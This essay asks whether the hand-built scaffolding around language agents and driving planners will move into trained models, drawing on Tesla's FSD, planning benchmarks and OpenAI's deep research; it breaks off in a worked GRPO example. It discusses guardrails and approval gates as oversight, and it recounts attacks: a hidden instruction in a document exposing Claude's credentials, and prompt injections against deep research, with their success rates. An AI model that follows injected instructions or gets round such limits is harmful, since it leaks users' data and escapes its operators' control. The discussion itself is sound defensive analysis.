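# Will hand-built scaffolding around language agents be absorbed into end-to-end models?

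## What surrounds a language model in an agent, and what absorbing it would mean

A language agent is a program in which a large language model chooses actions and ordinary code carries them out. With coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, the user describes a bug, and the agent reads files, edits them and runs tests until the bug is gone. Developers call the code around the model a scaffold, or a harness. They wrote much of it because earlier models could not plan, choose tools or keep track of a long job unaided, and they have been deleting parts of it as models improve. Self-driving developers have also replaced hand-written code with learned models, as Tesla did with its driving planner. People who build agents disagree about how much of the scaffold models will replace. The disagreement matters for safety because the code that makes up for a model's weaknesses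 is often in the same file as the code that limits what a strong model can do.

### The model and the code around it

On its own, a language model takes in text and puts out text. It has no memory between calls and cannot open a file or send an email, according to the glossary in Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026). It can write a request for such an action in an agreed format, but another program has to act on it. The surrounding code also makes the conversation appear continuous. Anthropic's interface for developers is stateless, according to Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026), so at every step the code resends the past actions, the instructions and the tool descriptions.

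Hugging Face uses "scaffolding" for the instructions and tool descriptions, and "harness" for the code that runs the model. Few others follow this distinction. Below, "scaffold" means all the code and fixed prompts that turn a model into an agent. The model inside a scaffold is called its backbone.

The loop is the only part that every agent needs. The model picks an action, the code executes it and returns the result, and this repeats until the model marks the job finished or reaches a limit. A scaffold with little else is a plain loop. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) examines the source code of eleven agents, most of them for coding. The smallest, mini-SWE-agent, has roughly 100 lines, compared with about 1.12 million for Codex. It consists of a loop, a prompt template, one tool (a command line), a list of messages, and limits on cost and steps.

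Larger scaffolds may add a planner, which decides the sequence of steps, such as an agent's subtasks or a car's path. Tool routing decides which tool, model or sub-agent handles a step. A sub-agent is a second agent that takes on one subtask and reports back. Memory management is needed because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. One common technique is compaction, which replaces a long history with a shorter state from which the model continues. Another is to let the model write notes to files and read them later.

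Guardrails block or limit actions, whatever the model proposes. Examples include spending caps and checkers, which are separate components that inspect each proposed action and can reject it before it takes effect. A checker may be a few lines of rules or a second model. Barbaste and colleagues found that Codex has both kinds.

All of this acts on an execution environment, which consists of the files, the shell (the command line used to start programs) and any network connections the agent has. Developers usually put the environment in a sandbox, a walled-off space where a mistaken command can damage only what is inside. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes separating the sandbox from the loop, and both from the log of events, so that each can fail or change without breaking the others.

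### One refund, written twice

Suppose a shop wants an agent to handle refunds, and a customer writes that one of the two mugs in her order arrived broken. In 2023 a developer would probably have written a script that called the model at fixed points. This design resembles that of older dialogue systems. *Beyond Pipelines* (Sang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) describes those systems as often having separate modules for understanding intent, managing the dialogue and generating a response. The comments on the right show what happens to each line once the shop moves to a plain loop.

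```
 1  intent   = model("Refund, delivery or other?", message)     # vanishes
 2  if intent != "refund": send_to_other_script(message); stop  # vanishes
 3  order_id = model("Find the order number", message)          # vanishes
 4  order    = orders.look_up(order_id)                         # remains, as a tool
 5  rules    = policy.search(order.category)                    # remains, as a tool
 6  verdict  = model("Is a refund due?", order, rules, message) # vanishes
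 7  if verdict == "no": send(REFUSAL_TEMPLATE); stop            # vanishes
 8  if order.total > 200: wait_for_human_approval(order)        # remains, but moves
 9  payments.refund(order_id, order.total)                      # remains, as a tool
10  audit_log.write(order_id, verdict)                          # remains
11  send(model("Write a friendly reply", verdict))              # vanishes
```

The plain loop looks like this:

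```
 1  history = [instructions, tool_descriptions, message]
 2  for step in range(30):
 3      action = model(history)
 4      if action.is_final_reply: send(action.text); stop
 5      if action.tool == "refund" and action.amount > 200:
 6          wait_for_human_approval(action)
 7      result = execute(action)
 8      audit_log.write(action, result)
 9      history.append(action, result)
```

Line 9 of the script wrongly refunds the whole order because nobody foresaw a customer with one good mug and one broken one. The developer could add a branch for that case, and then another for a customer who has lost her order number. In the loop, a capable model looks up the order, sees two mugs and proposes a refund for one. Six of the script's eleven lines are then no longer needed. Those lines either set the sequence of steps or made a judgement about language. The other five give access to the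 shop's records and money, limit that access, or record what happened.

Two guarantees also disappear with them. In the script, every path from a message to a payment went through line 8, and line 9 could pay only once. The loop guarantees neither. Two refunds of 150 will pass a check that would have stopped one refund of 300, unless the developer keeps a running total for each order. So the developer now has to write a separate rule for a limit that the order of the script's lines used to enforce.

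The check also depends on what else the agent can access. If the shop gives it a general shell with access to the payment system, the model can issue a refund by typing a command, and line 5 never runs. As Anthropic notes in its advice on scaffold design, the scaffold receives only a string of text from a shell, in the same form for every action, while a dedicated tool has named arguments, such as an amount, that code can intercept or log. Anthropic suggests dedicated tools especially for actions that are hard to reverse.

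Sang and colleagues express the difference between the two designs in formulas. The model's policy, π_θ, is the probabilities it gives to possible actions in a given situation, where θ is its trained parameters. In a pipeline-based agent, the action is *a* = *f*(π_θ), where *f* is the handcrafted logic that constrains the model. In what they call a model-native agent, π_agent ≡ π_θ, meaning that the agent's policy is the model's policy. Their survey traces a shift from the first design to the second in planning, tool use and memory. Taken literally, the second formula rules out line 5 of the loop, because an approval gate that can overrule the model is itself an *f*. Sang and colleagues probably do not mean it so strictly. They expect the code around the model to stop making up for missing abilities and instead provide support, such as managing agents' identities and tracing what they did.

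### Four outcomes under one word

"Absorbed" can refer to at least four outcomes for a piece of scaffolding, and arguments about it often go wrong because the two sides mean different ones.

In the strict sense, a function is absorbed when it moves into the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The model then performs the function itself, and the developer can delete the code. This typically happens in post-training, which follows the initial text prediction stage and now includes reinforcement learning on tasks. The most thorough version is end-to-end training, which adjusts one learned system based on the final result of a whole task, with no hand-written stages between input and action. *Scaling Managed Agents* gives a small example of code that could be deleted. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work early as it neared the end of its context window, so engineers added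 code that cleared the context and started afresh. Claude Opus 4.5 no longer did this, so the resets became unnecessary. Other claims of absorption need more care. McAteer (2026), in *The Evolution of the Agent Harness*, cites OpenAI's description of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as the first model "natively trained" to work across several context windows through compaction. This shows that the model was trained for compaction, but not that the code that triggers compaction is gone.

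The model can instead write the procedure itself, in the middle of the job. If a customer disputes forty charges, for example, the model could call the look-up tool forty times, or write a short program that fetches all forty orders and prints only the ones that don't match. Anthropic reports that letting Claude Opus 4.6 filter its own tool results in this way raised its accuracy on BrowseComp, a test of web browsing, from 45.3% to 61.6%. *Hidden Technical Debt of AI Systems* (Lee, 2026) describes a browser agent that found it had no function for uploading files, wrote one, and continued the task. A person could still read the code in these cases, but no developer wrote it, and the next run may produce different code.

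An automatic search can also produce the code, which then stays outside the model. An outer program generates variants of the prompts, tools and control flow, scores them on a set of tasks and keeps the best. Lee names two such systems, Meta-Harness and AutoHarness, and thinks the tuned scaffold beats hand-built defaults on the tasks it was tuned for but loses to a generic one on neighbouring tasks. Barbaste and colleagues cite a more encouraging result, in which an automatically evolved scaffold kept its advantage across several families of models. Both can be true, because a scaffold may carry over to new models and still fail on new tasks.

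Or the code stays hand-written, as the limit of 200 does in both versions of the refund agent.

Each function in the driving and language-agent cases below is classified by these four outcomes, because one system can show several at once. The differences matter to anyone overseeing an agent, who can read a hand-written limit and change it in an afternoon but can't directly read a habit stored in the model's weights, and may need another round of training to change it reliably.

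### Sutton's argument and where it stops

People who expect scaffolds to disappear usually appeal to Rich Sutton's short essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Sutton looks back over seventy years of AI research and concludes that general methods that exploit computation end up far ahead of methods that build in human knowledge of the problem. He argues that computation keeps getting cheaper but looks fixed within a single project, so the obvious way to improve a system is to add knowledge of the domain. This helps at first but later plateaus, and the added knowledge tends to complicate the system in ways that make it worse at using extra computation. Eventually search or learning at a larger scale overtakes it.

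His best-known example is chess. The program that beat Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, which dismayed researchers who had tried to encode an understanding of the game. He tells similar stories about Go, speech recognition and computer vision. The refund script fits the pattern fairly well, because the lines that disappear from it are a developer's ideas about how to process a complaint.

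Sutton does not say that all built-in structure will disappear. He notes that modern vision networks still use convolution, which assumes that a pattern can appear anywhere in an image. The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within a week. *A Better Lesson* linked Sutton's essay with a preference, common among newcomers to the field, for massive computing power over any specialised design. Sutton's vision example is more moderate, because those networks still keep some specialised design.

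He also doesn't discuss safety limits. All his examples are contests over performance, such as Go, where a bad move harms no one, so his argument may not apply to these limits. The limit of 200 is the amount the shop will let a program spend on refunds without asking, not knowledge that a larger model might discover in a better form. The shop may change it next week for reasons that appear in no training data. The shop may well raise the limit as models improve, but the decision will still be the shop's, just as a chess program that learned its whole strategy from self-play still follows rules it did not set.

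### Who expects what

Noam Brown, who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, made a bold case for absorption in a 2025 Latent Space interview, *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*. "The ideal harness is no harness," he said. He pointed out that developers had built elaborate systems that called non-reasoning models many times to get something like reasoning, and then reasoning models did the same job from a single question, often better without the extra machinery. He expects today's scaffolds and routers to become unnecessary too, though he added that he could be wrong about routers.

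Lee thinks almost all of the scaffold will be absorbed into the next generation of models, and advises teams to treat what they build as disposable after 90 days. But he wants a deployed agent to have a narrow scaffold, with a short list of permitted tools, restricted credentials and approval for actions that change anything. McAteer lists permissions, identity, trust and legibility to humans as what should survive, and argues that permissions absorbed into a model would no longer be permissions.

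By contrast, Komesarook (2026), in *To Scaffold or Not to Scaffold*, argues that some things would still be hard for a model with unlimited context and excellent reasoning. He concedes that much scaffolding will go, such as code that splits a document into model-sized pieces. But some information does not exist until the agent acts and the world responds. For example, a returned mug spends three days in the post whichever model handles the refund. Other systems also change state while the model is still thinking. Human attention stays scarce as models improve, and organisations need audit trails and approval gates because someone has to answer for the result. He also points to constraints that make an error impossible, such as a database rule that rejects inconsistent entries, which remain useful however capable the model is.

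The two camps disagree less about permissions and audit than their slogans suggest, and more about whether models will eventually need no scaffolding to perform well. Addy Osmani, an engineer who writes about agents, holds in *Agent Harness Engineering* that a decent model with a great scaffold beats a great model with a bad one. An engineer at Anthropic who built a scaffold for writing whole applications started from the premise that every component encodes an assumption about what the model cannot do. With Opus 4.6 he could remove the code that split the work into short sprints, but he kept the planner because the model attempted too little without it. He concludes that the space of useful scaffolds "doesn't shrink as models improve" but moves. This is one engineer's experience with one kind of task, and a later model might make his planner unnecessary too.

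Barbaste and colleagues found that Codex grew from 621,000 lines to about 1.12 million in a single quarter. This growth gives little support to the view that models will absorb scaffolding, but it hardly refutes it, because much of the new code was for new features, including voice and a plugin marketplace. It may be more informative that, in the same quarter, the written rule against committing code (recording changes in a project's history) was removed from the newest Codex prompts and replaced by configuration settings. Barbaste and colleagues see this as part of a wider trend in which models internalise some norms, while rules of behaviour move from the prompt, which the model reads, to settings that the platform enforces.

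The sharpest disagreement concerns those enforced rules. Brown would give a chess-playing model a tool for checking whether a move is legal and let it decide whether to use it. That seems fine for chess, but he says himself that a robot cannot undo breaking something, and a guardrail is a check that the model cannot skip. Lee doubts that external checks can keep up, because the capability of each check is fixed while models keep improving, so he would rather shape the behaviour in training. This is a fair worry about a filter that has to recognise bad actions, but a much weaker objection to a limit that removes the model's access to something. In an early version of Anthropic's hosted agents, the code that Claude wrote ran in the same container as the access credentials, so a hostile instruction hidden in a document could expose them just by getting Claude to read its own environment. The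 engineers could have issued weaker credentials, but they decided that this would also rest on a guess about what Claude could not do with them, so they moved the credentials to where the sandbox cannot reach them.

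## Tesla: a hand-coded driving planner replaced by a learned one

Tesla's driving software is the best-known case of a developer deleting a large hand-written planner and training a model to do its work. The planner was one stage in a chain of programs called the modular stack, which *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes as the dominant design for more than two decades. Perception turns data from cameras and other sensors into a list of objects with positions and speeds. Prediction forecasts where each object will be over the next few seconds. Planning picks a path and speed for the car, and control converts the plan into steering, throttle and braking. Each stage passes the next a structured representation that people and programs can read, so engineers can test or replace one stage without changing the others.

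### Choosing a path by hand-written costs

A typical planner generates many candidate trajectories (paths with a speed at every moment), adds up penalties for each, and drives the cheapest. In symbols, it picks the trajectory τ with the lowest

J(τ) = w₁c₁(τ) + w₂c₂(τ) + … + wₙcₙ(τ)

where each *c* is a penalty that an engineer wrote and each *w* is a weight that an engineer chose. Look (2026), in *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones*, tests a planner of this kind whose penalties cover discomfort, speed, distance from the intended path, closeness to other road users and leaving the road. It discards any candidate that would collide.

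PDM-Closed is simple enough to describe almost in full. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, built it on a formula more than twenty years old, the Intelligent Driver Model, which sets the car's acceleration:

dv/dt = a · [1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s*/s)²]

Here *v* is the current speed, *v₀* the target speed, *s* the gap to the car ahead and *s\** the gap the car should keep. The constant *a* sets how hard the car accelerates, and *δ* sets how it eases off near the target speed. On an empty road the last term is close to zero, so the car speeds up until *v* reaches *v₀*. When the gap shrinks to *s\**, the expression in brackets drops to zero or below and the car stops accelerating.

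PDM-Closed runs this formula at five target speeds and three positions in the lane to produce 15 candidate plans. It simulates each plan for four seconds, assuming that all other road users keep their speed and direction, and scores it for rule compliance, progress and comfort. The car follows the plan with the best score, but brakes hard if that plan would lead to a crash within two seconds.

Such a planner is easy to read and change, but its weights are hard to set. In *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*, a talk at a workshop of the computer-vision conference ICCV, Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy (2025), showed a car steering around a large puddle by crossing into the empty oncoming lane. If a planner assigns a penalty of 10 to entering that lane and 3 to driving through a puddle, it will always drive through the puddle. If an engineer cuts the first penalty to 2, the car will also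 swerve around puddles on blind bends. The engineer could make the penalty depend on how far ahead the road is visible, and then on how deep the puddle looks, but each fix adds a term that someone has to balance against all the others.

### What the stages fail to pass on

Engineers also have to choose what the perception system passes to the planner. Suppose the system estimates a 40% chance that a shape behind a parked van is a child, but passes on only objects above 50%. The shape is then missing from the planner's input. Lowering the threshold makes the car brake for shadows, and passing the probability along requires every later stage to handle uncertain objects, which Elluswamy calls really hard. A fixed list of fields also leaves things out, such as which way a pedestrian is looking.

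Separate training makes this worse because developers score the perception system on how well it finds objects, not on how well the car drives. Missing a parked car on a side street may lower its score as much as missing the child.

Training through the whole chain avoids the problem by letting driving errors correct perception. Write perception as z = h(x; θ), where *x* is the camera image and *θ* the trained parameters, and the planner as a = g(z). If *L* measures how bad the resulting action is, the chain rule gives

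∂L/∂θ = (∂L/∂a) · (∂a/∂z) · (∂z/∂θ)

This product points in the direction that makes the driving worse fastest, so training moves *θ* a small step the opposite way. A hard threshold blocks the gradient, because a small change in perception has no effect on the planner if the object stays below 50%. Without the threshold, *z* no longer has to be a list that people designed. Training turns it into whatever set of numbers helps the planner most, and people generally can't interpret them.

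End-to-end training doesn't require a single undivided network. In Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov points out that "end-to-end" describes a way of training, and that developers can keep separate modules and still train through them. Waymo does this, partly because it considers a single network too hard to validate.

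### What Tesla says it changed

Tesla released version 12 of Full Self-Driving (FSD), its driver-assistance software, to ordinary customers in early 2024. *End-to-End*, a machine-translated article from the Chinese outlet 42how, reports that the release notes describe a single end-to-end neural network for city streets. Tesla trained the network on millions of video clips, and it replaced more than 300,000 lines of C++ code.

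By October 2022, Tesla's planner already used neural networks to propose trajectories, alongside a large amount of rule code, according to 42how. That December, an engineer named Dhaval Shroff showed Elon Musk a planner that learned from human drivers. His team analysed about 10 million clips from customers' cars, and graders in Buffalo, New York, picked out driving worthy of a five-star Uber driver. The team found that the network needed at least a million clips to work well.

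Elluswamy gave several reasons for the switch. Human preferences, such as how early to brake, depend on the situation and are hard to write down. The interface between perception and planning loses information. A network also does the same amount of computation in every scene, so its response time is predictable. Hand-written code with many branches can take longer in complicated scenes. He conceded that Tesla had worked on the explicit approach because it was much easier to debug. His solution is for the same network to also output objects, traffic lights or an explanation in words, though only the control actions move the car.

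All of this is Tesla's own account. The examples, including a car that waits for the last of several chickens to cross, are clips that Tesla selected. When 42how published its article, Tesla had not explained publicly how it merged the old modules into one network, and 42how expected some human-written rules to remain. Understanding AI suspects that Tesla plays down the modularity of its system for marketing. The notes for version 15, printed in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026), suggest that the software around the network was doing more than the slogan implies. Navigation was not learned end to end until this version, in November 2026, and at first only for the start and end of a trip. Tesla claims in the same notes a 25-fold improvement in "critical intervention rate" but does not say how it measured this. Tesla probably did delete a very large hand-written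 planner, but there is little evidence for the much stronger claim that no hand-written decisions remain.

As of December 2026, customers still have to supervise the software in their own cars, but Tesla runs an unsupervised taxi service in Texas. *Tesla Cybercab without steering wheel and pedals expands public rides to Dallas* (2026), an article in the Tesla-friendly outlet Teslarati, dates the first unsupervised rides in Dallas to April, and the first in the Cybercab, a two-seater with no steering wheel, to September in Austin and November in Dallas. *Tesla expands Austin Robotaxi geofence to include major suburbs* (2026) reports that the Austin zone reached 690 square miles on December 2 and that the whole fleet has passed 10 million autonomous miles.

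The size of Tesla's taxi fleet is less certain. *Tesla confirms Cybercab launch coming next week* (Lambert, 2026) put it at about two dozen cars in August. By November 10, Texas had 1,302 Tesla vehicles on its register, but the register counts the cars a company may run, not those carrying passengers (Teslarati, *Tesla overtakes Waymo in Texas as Robotaxi fleet performs shock flip*, 2026). In California, every Tesla taxi still has a human safety driver (Teslarati, *Tesla, Zoox, Waymo get clear path for robotaxi airport pickups in California*, 2026). Tesla now aims to introduce unsupervised driving in customers' own cars in the second quarter of 2027, and only inside the taxi zones (Lambert, *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones*, 2026).

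A learned planner can carry passengers with nobody at the wheel, at least in chosen areas. This doesn't show that it is safer than a good hand-written one, and 10 million miles is too few to compare their rates of fatal crashes, since the US averages only a little over one road death per 100 million miles driven.

### The rule-based planner that won

Public benchmarks allow a more direct comparison of hand-coded and learned planners. In 2023 Dauner and colleagues tested both kinds on nuPlan, a simulator built from 1,300 hours of recorded driving. In closed-loop tests, the planner controls the simulated car, so its mistakes affect what happens next. On Val14, a set of 1,118 such scenarios, the hand-coded planner PDM-Closed scored 92 out of 100 when the surrounding cars reacted to it. The best learned planner scored 72, below the 77 scored by the Intelligent Driver Model, a simpler hand-coded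 planner.

The learned planners were much better at the open-loop test, which measures how well a planner predicts what the human driver did in the recording. Dauner and colleagues found a trade-off between prediction and driving. Their small predictor, PDM-Open, scored 86 for prediction and 54 for driving. Its small errors pushed the car into positions that were rare in the recordings, where it made larger errors, until the car left the road.

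This result was embarrassing for learned planning, but the test favoured PDM-Closed in two ways. PDM-Closed scores its candidate trajectories with a function that closely resembles the benchmark's own, and the simulated traffic follows the Intelligent Driver Model, the formula at the core of PDM-Closed. When *nuPlan-R* (2025) made the simulated traffic more realistic, rule-based planners scored lower, and so did a hybrid planner that had relied on rules to raise its score.

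Learned planners have since caught up. The table below gives scores on Val14 with reactive traffic and on InterPlan, a set of rare situations such as accident sites and jaywalking pedestrians. The Mosaic row comes from *Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026), and the other rows come from *TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026).

| Planner | How it chooses | Val14 | InterPlan |
|---|---|---|---|
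| PDM-Closed | Hand-written rules | 92.13 | 42 |
| FlowDrive | Learned from human driving | 85.37 | 36.96 |
| FlowDrive with guidance and PDM scoring | Learned, then rules | 92.96 | 44.05 |
| Mosaic | FlowDrive hybrid and PDM-Closed behind a shared checker | 94.18 | 54.10 |
| CaRL | Reinforcement learning | 90.60 | – |
| Gigaflow | Reinforcement learning by self-play | 93.8 | – |
| TerraZero | Reinforcement learning by self-play | 94.19 | 70.87 |

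Planners that imitate human driving still gain a lot from rules at run time. FlowDrive gains more than seven points on Val14 when it adds guidance and rule-based scoring. *CarPLAN* (2026), which also imitates human driving, scores 84.6 alone and reports results with rule-based post-processing separately. Le Large and colleagues say most learned planning methods rely on this kind of post-processing. Their own system, Mosaic, combines two planners, rejects any proposal that would cause a collision within two seconds, and brakes if none is left. This cut at-fault collisions to 16, from 25 with either planner alone.

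TerraZero needs no such rules while it drives. It learned by trial and error in self-play, with copies of the same policy controlling the cars in a scene. Its lead over Mosaic on Val14 is a negligible hundredth of a point. Its lead on InterPlan is large, but Wu and colleagues work for Applied Intuition, the company that built the system. They trained it on generated construction zones, crashed cars and jaywalkers much like those in the test, and set some of the policy's inputs separately for each benchmark, without retraining it. Still, the 2023 result no longer supports a general claim that learned planners need rules to drive well in simulation.

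nuPlan gives every planner the true position of each object, so it can't show whether a learned planner copes better with flawed perception. Look tested this on HUGSIM, a simulator that renders camera images. UniAD, an end-to-end research model, kept its perception, and Look replaced only its planner with sixteen textbook ones. Nine of them scored higher than UniAD's own. The best raised the score from 32.0 to 41.8 out of 100, and hit a stationary car in 13 of 80 scenarios, compared with 31 for UniAD. This is awkward for the argument about lossy interfaces, since the textbook planners read the same lists and maps that supposedly lose so much. But UniAD is no longer a strong opponent. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TerraTransfer++*, report about 55 on HUGSIM for a learned camera-based planner, although differences in scenarios and scoring make that figure only roughly comparable.

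### What made the replacement possible

Few others could match the scale of Tesla's recordings of human driving. Elluswamy spoke of 500 years of driving, more than Tesla could store, which the company filters for rare events. Recordings are a weak source of examples of rare events such as collisions. Xiong and colleagues estimate that, at American crash rates, a collision occurs about once every 16,000 hours of driving.

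Their own planner shows that human demonstrations aren't strictly necessary. It first learned by self-play in a simulator that represents cars and roads as plain numbers, covering 2.4 billion kilometres in 96 hours on 16 processors. The team then trained a vision model to reproduce that policy's decisions from camera images, which took another 10 hours on 8 processors. This required about 2.1 million images paired with descriptions of the scene, but no human driving to copy. People still had to write the reward, with terms for reaching the goal, avoiding collisions, comfort and obeying traffic rules. These terms closely resemble the old planner's penalties. The choice of path has therefore been absorbed into the model's weights, while the hand-written penalties are now applied during training instead of in the car.

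Xiong and colleagues separated learning to drive from learning to see because, by their estimate, rendering camera images during self-play takes roughly 6,000 times as much compute as running a simulator that uses plain numbers instead of images.

Developers also need closed-loop tests, as PDM-Open showed. Elluswamy called evaluation the hardest of the three problems he discussed. Tesla built a network that generates eight consistent camera views in response to the car's actions. This lets Tesla test a new version of its driving software in simulation, including on past failures, before using it on the road.

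Finally, a driving model's output is small. Tesla's network maps about two billion input tokens to roughly two, which set the next steering and acceleration. The self-play policy of Xiong and colleagues picks one of 12 actions ten times a second. Developers can try billions of such actions in simulation and score the results automatically. A language agent with a shell can enter any command, and for a job like handling a refund, nobody has a simulator of the customer or an agreed way to score the outcome. Coding is closer to driving, since tests can score the result.

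### A behaviour that Tesla could switch off

In early 2022 Tesla recalled 53,822 cars because their software could roll through stop signs. Tesla's recall report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the American road safety regulator, lists the conditions, which amount to roughly this:

```
if (rolling_stop_enabled
    and all_way_stop
    and speed < 5.6 mph
    and no moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby
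    and visibility is good
    and every road's limit <= 30 mph):
        continue without stopping
else:
        stop
```

Someone had decided that rolling stops were acceptable, but the regulator disagreed. Tesla disabled the feature with a software update, in effect setting the first condition to false. The update left the rest of the planner alone, and a reviewer could confirm the change by reading the code. It guaranteed that the planner would no longer plan a rolling stop, though a car could still fail to stop if perception missed the sign.

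A planner that learned from human drivers has no such line of code to change. Many people roll through stop signs, and a grader looking for smooth driving may well approve. To correct the habit, developers would have to define what counts as a full stop, find the clips that show rolling stops, remove or outweigh them, and retrain. With reinforcement learning, they would raise the penalty for rolling stops and retrain. Either way, retraining changes weights that also handle merging, braking and everything else, so developers would have to retest all of it.

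Retraining on failures can work. *Learning from Mistakes* (2026) raised its planner's score from 65.25 to 78.38 on a set of hard nuPlan scenarios with reactive traffic, without any correction by rules at run time. But a better average doesn't mean that a particular behaviour is gone, and testing can only put an upper limit on how often it happens. If a car stops on all 3,000 test approaches to stop signs, developers can be 95% confident that it rolls through fewer than about one in 1,000 signs like those in the test. A fleet that passes a million signs a day could still roll through hundreds of them.

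Xiong and colleagues offer something closer to a switch. During self-play, they randomly varied the reward weights and gave them to the policy as an input, so one policy learned a range of driving styles. An operator could then increase the weight on traffic rules without retraining the policy. This discourages violations more strongly, within the range of weights used in training, but does not forbid them.

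The remaining option is to add a coded rule after the network to keep the car from crossing the line until it has stopped. This restores the old guarantee, but the rule needs the line's location, so the system has to keep producing at least one structured representation that end-to-end training had made optional. Tesla seems to keep some coded behaviour like this. In version 15 the car slows down for speed cameras, and if the driver cancels this twice at the same camera, the car saves the location and doesn't slow there again. The driver can delete saved locations from a menu, which suggests that ordinary code checks them against a stored list.

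## Research agents: training on whole tasks in place of a scripted plan

The web research agent is the closest counterpart to Tesla's planner among language agents. It takes a question, searches the web, reads what it finds and writes a report with sources. At each step, something has to decide what to look for next. In many early versions, a developer made that decision in advance by fixing the sequence in code.

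### A research plan written as code

A script of this kind plans, searches, summarises and writes, always in that order:

```
1  sections = model("List the sections this report needs", request)
2  for each section, in parallel:
3      pages = search(model("Write search queries", section))
4      notes = model("Summarise what matters here", pages)
5      drafts.add(model("Write this section", notes))
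6  report = join(drafts)
```

LangChain, a company that makes software for building agents, has an open-source research agent that began in late 2024 with a scripted plan of this kind. Martin (2025), who built it, lists the assumptions behind the plan: that every request splits into report sections, that workers should research and write the sections in parallel to save time, and that the model should not call tools itself, because models did this unreliably. Within months, tool calling had improved enough to make the last assumption out of date, but the script kept the agent from using the improvement.

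The first assumption fails on some ordinary questions. LangChain's *Open Deep Research* (2025) contrasts a request to compare two products, which needs a search on each, with a question like "Is X really true?", which may need a long search in one field where source quality matters most. If the worker on section three finds that the claim rests on a retracted study, the script gives it no way to tell the worker on section one.

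Martin's second version let a model plan the research and call tools, but it kept the assumption that each sub-agent should write its own section, and the reports were still disjointed. In the third version, he moved all the writing to a single final step. This version scored 43.5 on Deep Research Bench, a test of research reports. That put it in the top ten at the time and, by his account, close to agents trained with reinforcement learning. *The importance of Agent Harness in 2026* reports three redesigns of the LangChain agent in one year and five in six months at Manus, another agent developer.

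Martin gives no scores for the earlier versions, and the models were improving while he rewrote the code, so it is hard to say how much the rewriting contributed. Some of the structure also remained. The July 2025 design has fixed phases for clarifying the request, doing the research and writing the report. A supervisor model decides how many sub-agents to start and whether their findings are enough. When a single agent was asked to compare three AI companies' approaches to safety, it handled all three in one history and searched less deeply on each, so LangChain kept the sub-agents. In LangChain's later Deep Agents library, planning is a tool the model can call, according to Talk Python.

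LangChain's agent could take over more of the planning because other companies had trained better models, and LangChain didn't train one itself for this work.

### OpenAI trains the sequence of steps

OpenAI released its research agent, deep research, on 2 February 2025. Josh Tobin, one of its product leads, had earlier built agents at a startup as graphs of operations, where a model made some of the choices but a person had laid out the overall sequence. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s Deep Research Team on Why End-to-End Training is the Future*, he recalls that this approach produced a prototype quickly but failed in real use because nobody could foresee all the branches. The models also made poor decisions at the nodes of the graph because nobody had trained them for those decisions. Deep research has no such graph. Its other lead, Isa Fulford, describes the process as "all driven by the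 model itself".

The model is a version of OpenAI's o3 with a web browser and a tool for running Python code. According to OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025), it learned to plan a search over many steps, and to backtrack, through end-to-end reinforcement learning on hard browsing and reasoning tasks. Some training tasks had a known answer, while others were open-ended and came with a rubric listing what a good response should contain. A second model graded responses against the answer or rubric, according to OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025).

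The published scores are weaker evidence for end-to-end training than the interview suggests. Deep research scored 26.6% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, compared with 9.1% for OpenAI's earlier model o1, but deep research had a browser and Python, and o1 apparently had neither. On GAIA, a test that requires browsing and tools, deep research averaged 67.4%, only about four points above the previous best. Fulford gives part of the credit to o3. A fair test would compare o3 inside a good script with the version of o3 trained on whole tasks, but OpenAI's launch post doesn't include that comparison.

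Both leads still see a place for code. Fulford thinks a script makes sense when the workflow is specific and predictable. Tobin would enforce hard rules, such as a ban on accessing a database, with human-written logic rather than training.

OpenAI followed this advice in deep research itself. The model cannot open arbitrary web addresses, its Python tool has no internet connection, and a blocklist helps protect personal data. The limit on addresses guards against prompt injection, in which a web page contains hidden instructions for the agent, such as to visit an address with the user's password written into it. OpenAI also trained the model to ignore such instructions. Its text-based test attacks succeeded 1.5% to 4% of the time before the safety measures and at most 0.5% afterwards. The limit on addresses still helps when an attack gets through. The model therefore learned the order of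 steps in training, but OpenAI still wrote the limits on access by hand.

In July 2025 OpenAI combined deep research and Operator, its agent for using websites, in one product called ChatGPT agent. Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Just Released ChatGPT Agent, Its Most Powerful Agent Yet* describes it as a single agent with browsers, a terminal and connections to other services. A February 2026 update let users restrict deep research to trusted sites and interrupt it mid-search.

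Not everyone followed OpenAI. According to *Self-Optimizing Multi-Agent Systems for Deep Research* (2026), current research agents often still rely on hand-written prompts and a fixed architecture. The paper improves the scaffold by searching automatically for better prompts, without changing the model's weights. The resulting agents matched or beat those with expert-written prompts.

### How one score at the end changes the plan

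OpenAI says only that it used the same methods as for o1. Most of the open studies below use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm simple enough to work through by hand.

Suppose the task is to find the year a small museum opened, and the right answer is 1911. The museum's website prominently displays 1908, the year its founders began raising money. The model attempts the task four times. The runs differ because it picks each token (a word or part of a word) partly at random. A grader looks only at the final answers.

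| Run | What the agent did | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the website, doubted the date, searched old newspapers, answered 1911 | 1 | +1 |
| 2 | Read the website, answered 1908 | 0 | −1 |
| 3 | Found a different museum, answered 1923 | 0 | −1 |
| 4 | Searched old newspapers straight away, answered 1911 | 1 | +1 |

The advantage measures how much better a run did than the others in its group:

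Âᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ

Here *rᵢ* is the reward of run *i*, *μ* is the group's mean reward and *σ* its standard deviation. The mean of 1, 0, 0 and 1 is 0.5. Each reward lies 0.5 from the mean, so the standard deviation is also 0.5, and the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1.

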